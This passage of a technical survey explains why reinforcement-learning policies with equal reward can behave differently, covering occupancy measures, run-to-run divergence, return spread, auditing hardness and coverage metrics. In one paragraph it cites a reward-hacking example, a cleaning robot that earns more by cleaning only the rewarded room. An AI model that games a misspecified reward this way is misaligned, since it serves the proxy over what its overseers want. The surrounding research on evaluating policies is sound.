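# Measuring differences between reinforcement-learning policies that reward curves do not show

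## Policies, returns and the two meanings of internal structure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes how it acts to collect more reward later. Researchers train game players, robot controllers and simulated animals this way, and mostly judge the programs by how much reward they earn. That is a sensible first test, but two programs that earn the same reward can behave quite differently. The difference may not matter while their surroundings stay the same, but if a wall moves or an opponent changes tactics, one program may keep working while the other fails.

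### An agent in a maze

*D2 Actor Critic* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a hexagonal maze with a simulated mouse at one end, a goal at the other and a predator in between. The mouse receives +1 at the goal and −1 when the predator comes within 0.1 units of it. These rewards stand in for the water and the puffs of air that real mice receive in the laboratory version.

The simulated mouse is the agent. The walls, the goal and the predator make up the environment. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment (where the agent is, where the predator is, how both are moving), and an action is whatever the agent does next, such as a step in some direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, writes the cycle that follows as

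$$S_t \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$$

The agent meets a state, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new state, from which the cycle starts again.

The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. It is written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, so a policy can involve chance. At a certain fork, for example, the agent might go left eight times in ten. In current work the rule is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An episode is one attempt at the maze, which ends when the agent reaches the goal, is captured or hits a time limit. The episode's trajectory is its sequence of states and actions.

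The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. In the maze, one contact with the predator at step 5 would subtract 0.95 and leave the 15-step crossing with a return of about −0.09. The discount also affects which behaviour training favours. With $\gamma = 0.95$, hiding behind a wall for twenty steps reduces the goal's value to 36 percent of what it would have been without the delay, so the agent has much less reason to wait for the predator to pass.

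A mouse in a maze sees only part of the state because walls block its view. Murphy points out that the same view, such as a door, may occur in several places that each require a different action. The agent then needs memory. A common solution is a recurrent network, which carries internal activity, called its hidden state, from one step to the next, so that the agent's choice can depend on what the agent saw earlier.

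A training run is one training of an algorithm from one random seed. The seed sets the network's initial weights, the randomness in the agent's early choices, and often the noise and starting positions in the environment. According to *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different seeds can produce completely different learning curves even when the method and environment are fixed. Strictly speaking, an algorithm has a separate policy for each run, and for each moment within a run, so a claim about how its agents behave needs evidence from several runs.

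### What a reward curve averages away

A reward curve plots average return against training time, which researchers usually count in steps of interaction with the environment. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) examined the curves in a selection of influential papers and found no uniform practice for any element. Some curves show the return that the agent earns while it is still exploring. Others show the average return over test episodes, run with training paused and exploration switched off. The shaded band around the line may be a standard deviation, half of one, the full range of the runs, a confidence interval, or something the paper never states.

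Each point on the line results from several rounds of averaging, one of which is across runs. Suppose that seven of ten runs learn to cross the maze with a return of 0.9 and three never learn and stay at 0. The mean is 0.63, a return that no run achieved. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that results across runs can be lopsided or have two peaks, which makes the mean misleading. The band around the line may not help, because if it shows the standard error, it narrows as the number of runs grows, however much the runs differ. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that both the mean and its band can follow a trend that no single run follows. They prefer to draw every run and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, had already argued for reporting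 a trained agent's performance as a distribution instead of a single figure.

These fixes help, but they recover only part of the lost information. Each return in a distribution is still a sum over an episode, which discards where the agent went, in what order, and how it reacted when the predator appeared. A crossing by the left-hand corridor and an equally long one by the right-hand corridor both have a return of 0.86, so returns from more seeds still can't show which corridor the agent took.

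A success rate is coarser still, since it records only a yes or no for each episode, but it can show differences that average return misses. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that one policy reaches the goal in every episode but passes close to the predator once in half of them. Its return is 0 in those episodes and 1 in the rest, for an average of 0.5. A second policy reaches the goal without a close pass in half of its episodes and hides until time runs out in the others, so it also averages 0.5. If success means reaching the goal, the first policy scores 100 percent and the second 50 percent. If success means survival, the predator must not catch the agent, and the order reverses when a close pass counts as a capture. Readers therefore need to check what each study counted as success.

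### The occupancy measure

Between a single return and the complete recordings there is a useful middle level of description: how much of its time a policy spends in each state, and what it does there. This is the occupancy measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability that the agent is in that state and takes that action at step $t$, discounted by how late the step comes and summed over all steps. Dividing each occupancy by the total turns it into a share of time. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also gives an undiscounted version, the long-run fraction of steps that the agent spends on each pair. Summing over the actions gives the state occupancy, which covers only where the agent is.

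In a toy maze, for example, the agent starts at a fork, spends one step in the left or right corridor, and then reaches the goal, where the episode ends. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the policy chooses left with probability 0.8, the state occupancies are 1 for the start, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the left corridor, 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the right corridor and 0.81 for the goal. They add up to 2.71, so the left corridor accounts for about 27 percent of the discounted time.

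The expected return follows directly, because it is the occupancy of each pair multiplied by the reward there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

With a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the toy policy earns 0.81. A policy that goes left only one time in ten also earns 0.81, although its corridor occupancies, 0.09 and 0.81, are quite different from the toy policy's. The return depends on the occupancy only through the reward, so what happens in places without reward doesn't affect it unless it changes the time at which the agent reaches the goal.

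The occupancy measure also misses some differences between policies. For a policy without memory, dividing the occupancy of each action in a state by the total for that state recovers the policy's rule, but only for states the policy visits. For all other states, as *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes, the rule could be anything. This is a problem because a change in the environment tends to push the agent into those states.

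The measure also ignores order. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the definition to policies with memory, provided the memory resets at the start of each episode. For example, two such policies might face two forks in a row, where the corridors rejoin before the second fork. The first policy picks left or right with equal probability at the first fork and repeats that choice at the second. The other picks independently at each fork, again with equal probability. Both spend equal time in all four corridors, so their occupancies are identical, even though the first policy has two possible routes and the other has four. Comparing routes therefore requires comparing whole trajectories.

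### Two meanings of internal structure

Researchers who look beyond reward often say they want to study a policy's "internal structure". The phrase has two meanings, which require different evidence.

In the behavioural sense, internal structure is the pattern of behaviour that a policy can produce, including its routes, its habits and its response to threats. This pattern includes responses to situations that training never presented. An experimenter can study it by watching the agent, possibly in many different environments, without needing to inspect the network.

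In the representational sense, internal structure is what the network represents and computes as it turns observations into actions. For example, the simulated mouse's hidden state might encode its position, or the place where it last saw the predator. Testing this requires recording the network's activity and relating it to the world, such as by training a decoder, a simple model that predicts position from the hidden state.

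Zhang and colleagues use "internal structure" in the behavioural sense. They offer the predator maze as a testbed for "the internal structure of learned policies", under which they list diversity and strategic flexibility, and they call such qualities "often hidden behind reward curves". They measure how much of the maze the agents visit, how often the agents survive and how they perform in an unfamiliar maze. All of these measurements come from watching the agents move. The word "internal" is a little unfortunate, since it could lead a reader to expect an account of the network, which the maze experiment does not provide.

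Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, examine internal structure in both senses. They built ForageWorld, a simulated world in which agents with recurrent networks look for food and water and avoid predators. They analyse the agents' paths and choices, and also use decoders trained on the agents' hidden states.

Knowing one kind of structure is not enough to determine the other. Two simulated mice could take the same route through the training maze, one by keeping track of its position and the other by always following the wall on its left. Their recorded behaviour would match until somebody removed a piece of that wall. Conversely, a decoder may recover the predator's last position from an agent's hidden state even though the agent doesn't use that information to act. Evidence about the network can therefore explain what an agent does only once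 it has been linked to the agent's behaviour.

### Three things called adaptation

The term "adaptation" is similarly ambiguous. Murphy's general model of an agent helps clarify it by separating three things that change over time: the state of the environment, the internal state of the agent, and the parameters of the policy (the weights, if the policy is a neural network).

Sometimes only the environment changes. If a wall is moved, a policy with frozen weights and no memory applies the same rule to its new observations. It may succeed or fail, but the agent itself stays the same. Zero-shot transfer tests this kind of robustness by putting a trained policy in a changed environment without further training. Zhang and colleagues do this when they move their agents to an unfamiliar maze.

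A recurrent policy can also adapt during an episode while its weights stay frozen. For example, if the agent finds the left corridor blocked, its hidden state can record this, and the agent goes right on the next approach. The adjustment lasts until the episode ends and the hidden state resets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues freeze the weights throughout their behavioural analyses and place the agents in arenas new to them, so any change in how an agent uses an arena as it becomes familiar happens without a change to its weights.

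Further training after a change alters the weights, so it produces a new policy. The speed of recovery depends on the learning algorithm as well as the initial policy.

A good zero-shot score from a recurrent agent could mean that its fixed rule already suited the new maze, or that its hidden state came to encode the new layout during the episode. A single average over whole episodes cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the early and late parts of each episode would help.

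Researchers have several measures for what the return leaves out. All but the last in the table work from behaviour alone.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| State density and coverage | Where does the policy spend its time, and how much of the available space does it use? |
| Trajectory diversity | How much do the trajectories of one policy differ from each other? |
| Distance between policies | How differently do two policies behave? |
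| Survival rate | How often does the agent get through an episode without the predator catching it? |
| Zero-shot transfer | How well does a trained policy do in a changed environment with no further training? |
| Exploitability | How much does the policy lose against the best possible opponent, compared with optimal play? |
| Decoding of hidden states | Which variables, such as position, can a simple model predict from the network's activity? |

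## Why policies with equal reward can behave differently

Because the expected return is a weighted sum of the occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights, two policies A and B earn the same whenever the differences between their occupancies cancel out under those weights:

$$\sum_{s,a} \left(\eta^{A}(s,a) - \eta^{B}(s,a)\right) R(s,a) = 0$$

Requiring equal return imposes only one equation on the occupancy measure, which has one entry for each state-action pair. In a maze with 100 states and four actions, that makes 400 entries. They must satisfy one condition per state (roughly, the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there), which leaves 300 that can vary freely. Fixing the return removes one more, so policies with equal return can differ in 299 independent directions.

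The exception is the highest possible return, which sometimes only one occupancy measure achieves, for example when a maze has a single shortest route and delay lowers the return. Several occupancy measures can share the highest return when the reward doesn't distinguish between them. This often happens with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, because routes of equal length then earn the same return.

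Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the calculation of a policy's score into two steps. First, the policy and the environment determine the occupancy measure, independently of the reward. The reward then turns that measure into a score. Both steps lose information, because many policies can share one occupancy measure (*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, 2024) and many occupancy measures have the same score. Even policies that act identically in every state may differ inside the network.

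### Three policies in a two-corridor maze

Suppose a maze has two corridors from the start to the goal, each ten cells long and two lanes wide. Every step moves the agent one cell forward, in either lane, so every route takes ten steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward.

- Policy A always takes the same lane of the left corridor.
- Policy B tosses a coin to choose a corridor and then keeps to one lane. On the left, it uses the same lane as A.
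- Policy C always goes left and picks a lane at random at each step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, all three policies earn 0.90 in every episode, but their occupancies are quite different. Ignoring discounting, A visits each of ten cells once. B averages half a visit to each of twenty cells, ten in each corridor. C also averages half a visit to each of twenty cells, but all of them are on the left. These differences don't affect the return because the reward in every corridor cell is zero.

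Now a wall blocks the left corridor. The policies stay fixed, and none has learned to turn back, so A and C never arrive and their return is 0. B chooses by coin flip, so it takes the right corridor and arrives half the time, for an expected return of 0.45.

C has 1,024 possible routes (two choices at each of ten steps) and B has only two, yet C does no better than A, because all of C's routes run through the corridor that closed. The amount of variety in a policy's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it will cope with a change, because it matters whether any of that behaviour still works afterwards.

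### Training runs that reach the same score by different means

Nothing in the maze's reward favours one of these policies over the others, so chance during training can decide which one a run produces. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far apart the runs of a single algorithm end up. Their definition, for an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, is

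$$\mathcal{V}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i, \pi_j}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right] \right]$$

This measure is the average difference between how two policies, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, from independent runs choose their actions in the same state. The average is over pairs of runs and over states drawn from $\mu$, the mixture of states that the algorithm's trained policies visit. A low value means that the runs behave alike.

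$D$ is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two policies have the same action probabilities, and it grows without limit as the probability that each policy gives to the other's most likely actions approaches zero. If one policy goes left at a fork 90 percent of the time and the other does so 10 percent of the time, the divergence is about 1.8. At 99 percent and 1 percent, it is about 4.5.

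Hussing and colleagues tested each method on 18 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged cheetah run. They trained each method ten times per task, for two million steps each time, and recorded 20 test episodes from every final policy. For each method, they pooled the states from all ten runs and compared every pair of policies on that set. They kept the sets separate because they wanted to measure how much a method's policies vary in the states those policies actually reach.

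Both standard methods tested earned high returns, but the divergence between runs of each method was very large. In three ordinary runs on the cheetah task, the cheetah started from the same position but set off with a small hop in one, at a walk in another, and with a medium hop into a larger jump in the third.

These methods estimate the value of each action and favour the better ones, more strongly when a setting called the temperature is lower. As a simplified example, suppose one run estimates the value of going left at 1.0 and right at 0.9, and another run estimates the reverse. At a temperature of 0.02, the first run goes left more than 99 percent of the time and the second less than 1 percent, so an error of 0.1 in the estimates is enough to produce opposite behaviour. At a temperature of 0.2, the figures are 62 and 38 percent, and the divergence falls from 4.9 to 0.12.

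Hussing and colleagues based their remedy, QED, on this relationship. Ideally, the temperature would rise where value estimates differ between runs, but those differences can't be measured from within a single run. QED instead uses the disagreement between two value estimators trained side by side in the same run. Across tasks, this disagreement early in training accounted for 77 percent of the variation in how much value estimates differed between runs.

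QED cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold and, with a well-chosen setting, did not reduce the return. Minimizing the divergence reduced the return by roughly 5 percent for one base method and more than 10 percent for the other. For the more robust base method, QED also cut the variation in returns by up to half. On the cheetah task, all the QED runs compared began with the same wide jump.

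The hundredfold drop in KL divergence probably overstates how much more alike the policies became, because QED also makes actions more random, and randomness lowers the divergence by itself. For two bell-shaped action distributions with a fixed gap between their averages, doubling both standard deviations divides the divergence by four. Hussing and colleagues therefore also compared the actions themselves over 100-step episodes and found a large drop in the differences there too, so the policies did become more alike.

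Consistency also does not guarantee robustness. If ten runs all learned policy A, their divergence would be zero, but a wall across the left corridor would make them all fail. Hussing and colleagues do not settle when developers should preserve variety between runs and when they should remove it.

### What the spread of returns adds

Two earlier papers studied how returns vary around their average to find differences that the average does not show. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2024) illustrates the problem with a robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb breakfast on 85 percent of days and burns the eggs on the rest. Another makes a slightly less good breakfast every day. The two policies have equal expected returns, but most people would prefer the second.

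They proposed subtracting a penalty for spread from the average return:

$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\, \sigma_\pi$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the average return and $\alpha$ represents how much the user cares about consistency. The spread $\sigma_\pi$ is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the distances between each episode's return and the median return.

To test the score, the researchers trained each algorithm ten times and ran each resulting policy 256 times on two simulated robots, with the same kinds of noise in training and testing. On a four-legged robot with noisy actions, policies from SAC, a popular gradient-based algorithm, averaged a return of 6,752 with a spread of 119. Evolution strategies, which train by trying out many slightly altered copies of a network and moving towards the better ones, averaged 4,349 with a spread of 0.87. Which algorithm scores higher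 depends on $\alpha$, the weight the score gives to spread. The two tie when $\alpha$ is about 20, and the published comparison uses 2,000, which puts evolution strategies far ahead.

The median absolute deviation can miss infrequent failures. If the first robot gets a return of 1 on good days and 0 on bad ones, its median return is 1. Its return equals the median on 85 percent of days, so the median absolute deviation is 0 and the score ranks the two robots equal. Flageat and colleagues chose this measure because it resists outliers, but here the outliers are the burned eggs. The standard deviation, which they also consider, would be 0.36.

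In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, published a year earlier, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a measure better suited to rare disasters. Their left-tail probability is the chance that the return falls below half of its most common value. For the unreliable robot, that chance is 15 percent. However, their main analysis used deterministic policies and environments, so the variation in return came instead from changes to the network's weights. They gave a policy one more training update on a random batch of data and measured the return again.

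The experiment tested 1,000 single updates on each of 600 policies, which were taken from ten points in each of 20 training runs for three common algorithms. Policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of returns across these updates, and for many policies, up to roughly 10 percent of the updates led to unexpectedly poor returns. In these failures, the altered policy usually collected reward at the normal rate until a single misstep, after which it fell over or got stuck.

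Policies whose returns differed in spread also moved in visibly different ways. Rahn and colleagues compared two policies with similar returns for a one-legged hopping robot. One had a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster, and its returns after an update had a thick lower tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and its returns after an update stayed close to their average.

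Rahn and colleagues also blended pairs of policies by averaging their weights in varying proportions. Blends of policies from the same run almost always kept working, even when the policies were hundreds of thousands of updates apart, but blends of policies from different runs often collapsed. They conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours, which would fit the variation between runs that Hussing and colleagues later measured.

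Later work has tried to make policies less fragile in this sense. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, adjusted a standard algorithm, PPO, to discourage situations where the predicted returns include extreme outcomes. On a simulated walking robot, this reduced the standard deviation of returns after an update from 799 to 196, but on the cheetah it increased the standard deviation from 265 to 413. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how much the weights can be randomly changed before a policy can no longer do its task. It finds that policies from evolution strategies tolerate changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as policies from PPO, depending on the threshold for failure.

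Tolerance to changed weights may well help a policy when its environment changes, as Rahn and colleagues suggest, but these experiments did not test that. In the two-corridor maze, the spread of returns does not distinguish policies A, B and C before the wall appears, because each earns 0.90 in every episode.

### How hard it is to find a rare difference

If returns can't reveal a difference between policies, an auditor could look for one by checking what a trained policy would do in particular states. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, ask how many checks this takes. Their auditor has a list of $M$ candidate policies, all with nearly the best possible return but with clearly different occupancy measures, and must identify which one is in use. For each query, the auditor chooses a state and receives the policy's exact action probabilities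 there.

The answer depends on how many candidates a single query can expose. Suppose that in any given state, at most $b$ of them do something unusual and the rest respond identically. After $n$ queries, at most $nb$ candidates could have given themselves away. If the policy in use is not among those, the auditor can only guess. The chance of identifying it correctly is therefore at most

$$\frac{nb + 1}{M}$$

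For a 90 percent chance, the auditor needs at least $(0.9M - 1)/b$ queries. If there are 1,024 candidates and each does something unusual in a different place, $b$ is 1 and the auditor needs at least 921 queries.

Shihab and colleagues construct an environment where this happens. The environment first sends the agent down one of $M$ branches at random. Every step earns the same reward whatever the agent does, so all policies earn equal reward. Candidate policy $i$ behaves unusually only on branch $i$, so an auditor has to try the branches roughly one by one.

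The word "exponentially" in the paper's title refers to the variety among the candidates, which Shihab and colleagues measure in bits. Ten bits correspond to 1,024 distinguishable candidates, and twenty bits to about a million, for which the auditor needs about 944,000 queries. The search is still small relative to the environment, since the version with 1,024 branches has over 16 million states. Auditing becomes intractable when a difference could be in too many places to check, which could easily be the case for an agent that takes camera images as input.

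An audit can be easy even when many policies are equally good. An eight-by-eight grid has 3,432 shortest routes from corner to corner, but an auditor can find which one a policy takes with 14 queries, by asking for its action at the start, moving to the next cell and asking again. Each answer rules out many routes. The two-corridor maze is also easy, since one query at the entrance separates B from A and C. Audits are hard when policies agree almost everywhere and differ in a few rare situations.

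Audits get harder still if a query returns a single sampled action instead of exact probabilities. The number of samples needed then grows with $M$ divided by the information each sample provides. If a policy goes left 54 percent of the time instead of 50 at one unknown place out of 1,024, the auditor needs on the order of 640,000 samples to detect it. A larger difference takes far fewer samples to find. For agents trained on a simplified version of the video game Breakout, Shihab and colleagues calculate that detecting a complete switch of the preferred action on one of 10,000 screens takes at least about 2,800 samples, although a practical method might use 128,000.

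They also propose shrinking the problem in advance by subtracting a penalty from a policy's return, proportional to the distance between its occupancy measure and that of a trusted reference policy. On a six-by-six grid with 252 equally short routes, a mild penalty left 16 acceptable routes and a stronger one left only the reference. The method requires an optimal policy that somebody has already checked. It also removes alternatives that might be useful later. For example, a reference that always goes left would rule out policy B.

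Even a successful audit of this kind does not cover what a policy would do in states it never reaches, such as what policy A would do in front of a wall in the left corridor. Shihab and colleagues count an audit as successful when it recovers the occupancy measure closely enough, and the occupancy measure contains no information about behavior in those states.

### Better rewards and wider tests

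One objection is that the reward or the tests were too crude. Developers who care which corridor the agent uses can include that in the reward, and they can add walls to the tests if they worry about walls.

Changing the reward works when developers know which behaviour they want and that behaviour affects the occupancy measure. Any two different occupancy measures get different scores under some reward. For example, a bonus of 0.01 for each cell of the right corridor would put B ahead of A by about 0.05. But it would put a policy that always goes right further ahead, by about 0.10, and that policy fails as soon as a wall closes the right corridor. B is an even mixture of always going left and always going right, so under every reward of this kind its return is halfway between theirs and can't be higher than both.

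Developers could add a separate bonus for varied behaviour, which need not be a weighted sum of the occupancies. But a bonus for spreading visits over many cells would be the same for B and C, because both spread their ten visits evenly over twenty cells.

A reward that leaves something out can also rank a worse policy above a better one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the example of a robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. The robot then earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that if all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions randomly, two rewards can avoid every such conflict only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. Avoiding conflicts is usually easier when only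 a limited set of policies is allowed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that ruling out every conflict is too restrictive a standard. It is a strict one, since a single reversed pair of policies is enough to fail it.

A reward defined on states and actions cannot distinguish policies by what they would do in states they never visit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses two policies that differ only in a state that neither reaches, so no such reward can rank one above the other. For example, two versions of policy A might differ only in that one would turn back at a wall and the other would keep pushing against it. In the open maze, where neither meets a wall, they would score the same under any such reward.

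Tests with walls would immediately distinguish those two versions. Wider tests work well when developers can list the likely changes and report the result for each separately. The table shows how often each policy reaches the goal in four versions of the maze. In the fourth version, an obstacle fills one cell of the lane that A uses, and an agent that bumps into it stays where it is and can choose again.

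| Maze | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wall across the left corridor | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Wall across the right corridor | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Obstacle in A's lane | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Each change gives a different ranking. C's random choice of lanes, which was useless against a full wall, gets it past the obstacle. Averaging the results can still hide these differences. If the tests close each corridor equally often, the three policies tie again, each arriving half the time.

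The choice of tests also matters because the ranking of two policies can depend on the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that two environments with the same reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders if the set of policies is large enough and the environments neither rank all policies identically nor treat them all as equal. Limiting the comparison to a short list of policies does not always prevent this. The theorem guarantees only that some such pair exists, so a test maze may still rank the policies of interest correctly. But developers can't count on that without knowing how the test maze differs from the place where the agent will work.

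## State density and coverage

Tests in changed mazes reveal only the differences that researchers thought to test for. To measure state density, researchers instead map where a policy spends its time in its ordinary environment, without choosing a particular change to test.

### From recordings to a map

The procedure has six steps.

1. Record episodes from the trained policy with its weights frozen.
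2. Choose which state variables to keep. In a maze this is usually position alone, and for a robot arm that inserts pegs into holes, *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) keeps only the arm's rotation about one axis.
3. Divide the range of those variables into cells. The arena in which Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compare mice with simulated agents has 331 hexagonal cells. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, split each variable of a continuous space into 50 bins.
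4. Count the time steps that the policy spends in each cell.
5. Divide each count by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
6. Draw the shares as a heat map, or reduce them to a single number.

If $n(c)$ is the count for cell $c$, the estimated density is

$$\hat d(c) = \frac{n(c)}{\sum_{c'} n(c')}$$

This estimates the undiscounted state occupancy at the resolution of a cell. Because the fourth step counts time spent in each cell, waiting changes the density even if the route stays the same. If policy A paused for ten steps in the first cell of its corridor, that cell's share would rise from 10 to 55 percent and the other nine would drop to 5 percent each. A researcher who cares only about routes can count each cell at most once per episode.

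### Coverage, entropy, overlap and distance

Coverage is the share of the $K$ available cells that the policy visits at least $m$ times:

$$\text{Cov}_m = \frac{|\{c : n(c) \ge m\}|}{K}$$

Zhang and colleagues, for example, use thresholds of 1 and 10 visits. The higher threshold is meant to exclude cells the agent entered only by accident. Coverage counts all cells that meet the threshold equally, whether they have ten visits or ten thousand.

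The entropy of the density takes frequency into account:

$$H(\hat d) = -\sum_c \hat d(c) \log_2 \hat d(c)$$

The entropy of a policy's state visits over $K$ cells is zero when the policy never leaves one cell and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when the policy spreads its time evenly over all of them. A policy that divides its time equally among $2^H$ cells has an entropy of $H$ bits. To compare environments of different sizes, researchers can divide the entropy by its maximum, as *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare* (2026) does. Entropy does not depend on where the cells are, so shuffling them on the map would leave it unchanged.

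To compare two agents, a researcher can divide the number of cells that both visit by the number that at least one of them visits:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A \cup C_B|}$$

Here $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the sets of visited cells. *METTA* (2026) applies this formula, the Jaccard similarity, to consecutive episodes of one agent. It first removes the starting cell, which the agent can't avoid. In the two-corridor maze, an agent that always goes left and one that always goes right have an overlap of 0. If the start and the goal counted as cells, the overlap would be 2 out of 22, or 9 percent. Overlap also ignores how often each cell is visited. Han and colleagues caution that the overlap they report between mice and agents reflects only whether both went to the same places.

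The total variation distance compares the full densities:

$$TV(A,B) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|\hat d_A(c) - \hat d_B(c)\right|$$

The total variation distance is the share of one agent's time that would have to move to other cells to match the other agent's density. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when one agent visits a cell that the other never enters. But it ignores how far apart the cells are. Moving all of A's visits to the neighbouring lane gives a distance of 1, and so does moving them to the other corridor. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance that can treat some states as similar, which would address this, but a person or, as in that paper, a trained network has to decide which states are similar.

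The two corridors contain 40 cells, excluding the start and the goal. A spends its time evenly across ten of them, and B and C each spend theirs evenly across twenty.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy | 3.32 bits | 4.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

B and C get the same scores, although only B ever uses the second corridor, because neither measure distinguishes a choice between two routes from jitter along one. Comparing the agents directly is slightly more informative. B and C share ten of the thirty cells that either visits, an overlap of 33 percent, and their total variation distance is 0.5, so they clearly differ. But A is also at a distance of 0.5 from both of them, and these figures don't show which difference would matter if a corridor closed. Determining that requires looking at the map and knowing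 where the walls are.

### Entropy without cells

Dividing the state space into cells becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 50 bins per variable, two variables give 2,500 cells and eight give about 39 trillion, nearly all of which would stay empty in any recording. For continuous spaces, researchers therefore often estimate entropy from the distances between recorded states. States in thinly visited regions lie further from their nearest neighbours, as *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) illustrates.

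The standard version is the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator:

$$\hat H = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \ln V_q + \frac{q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln r_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded states, $q$ is the number of variables, and $r_i$ is the distance from state $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. $V_q$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $q$ dimensions, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The formula works because a ball of radius $r_i$ around state $i$ holds about $k$ of the $N$ states, which gives a density estimate there.

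Using the same states to estimate the density and to average over it introduces a bias, as *Behavioral Entropy-Guided Dataset Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. The correction, given in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) as $\ln k - \psi(k)$, is 0.13 nats when $k$ is 4 (one nat is 1.44 bits).

Many studies keep only the average of $\ln r_i$. This shortened score is fine for ranking policies recorded in the same way, but it depends on the sample size. With two variables, doubling the number of states shrinks the typical distance by a factor of about 1.4 and lowers the score by 0.35. Even the full formula depends on the units, and switching both variables from metres to centimetres adds 9.2 nats. Rescaling each agent's data to its own spread does not solve this, because it would make an agent that never leaves one corner look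 as wide-ranging as one that roams the whole arena.

*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) has a sensible protocol for measuring state density and coverage. It runs the current policy in 64 fresh environments, keeps the same number of states from every run (50,500 per seed), and rescales all of them with one shared mean and standard deviation.

The theory behind the entropy estimate assumes independent samples, as *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration* (2023) notes in its definition, but an agent's successive positions are close together because it moves in small steps. Also, if an agent stands still for more than $k$ steps, some distances are zero and their logarithms are minus infinity. When training uses these distances as a bonus, the usual fix is to add 1 inside the logarithm. This keeps the values finite, but they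 no longer estimate the entropy.

### Entropy as a goal for training

State entropy became popular as an objective to maximise before researchers used it to describe finished policies. In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) asked what an agent could usefully learn without reward, and proposed that it learn to visit all states as evenly as possible.

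The algorithm builds a collection of policies by repeating a cycle. It estimates the collection's state density, creates a temporary reward that is higher in rarely visited states, trains a new policy on that reward and adds it to the collection. The temporary reward is roughly $-\log_2 \hat d(s)$, so it is 6.6 higher in a state with 0.1 percent of the visits than in a state with 10 percent. To use the collection, the agent draws one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, much as policy B does with its two corridors.

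Later work has changed both the method and the objective. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) finds high-entropy policies without repeatedly recording episodes, and performs competitively in deterministic grid worlds. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) points out that most studies build in a single definition of good coverage, and offers a family of definitions that runs from entropy to minimax criteria, which focus on the worst-covered states and actions. A formula in *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) also puts a lot of weight on what the agent misses:

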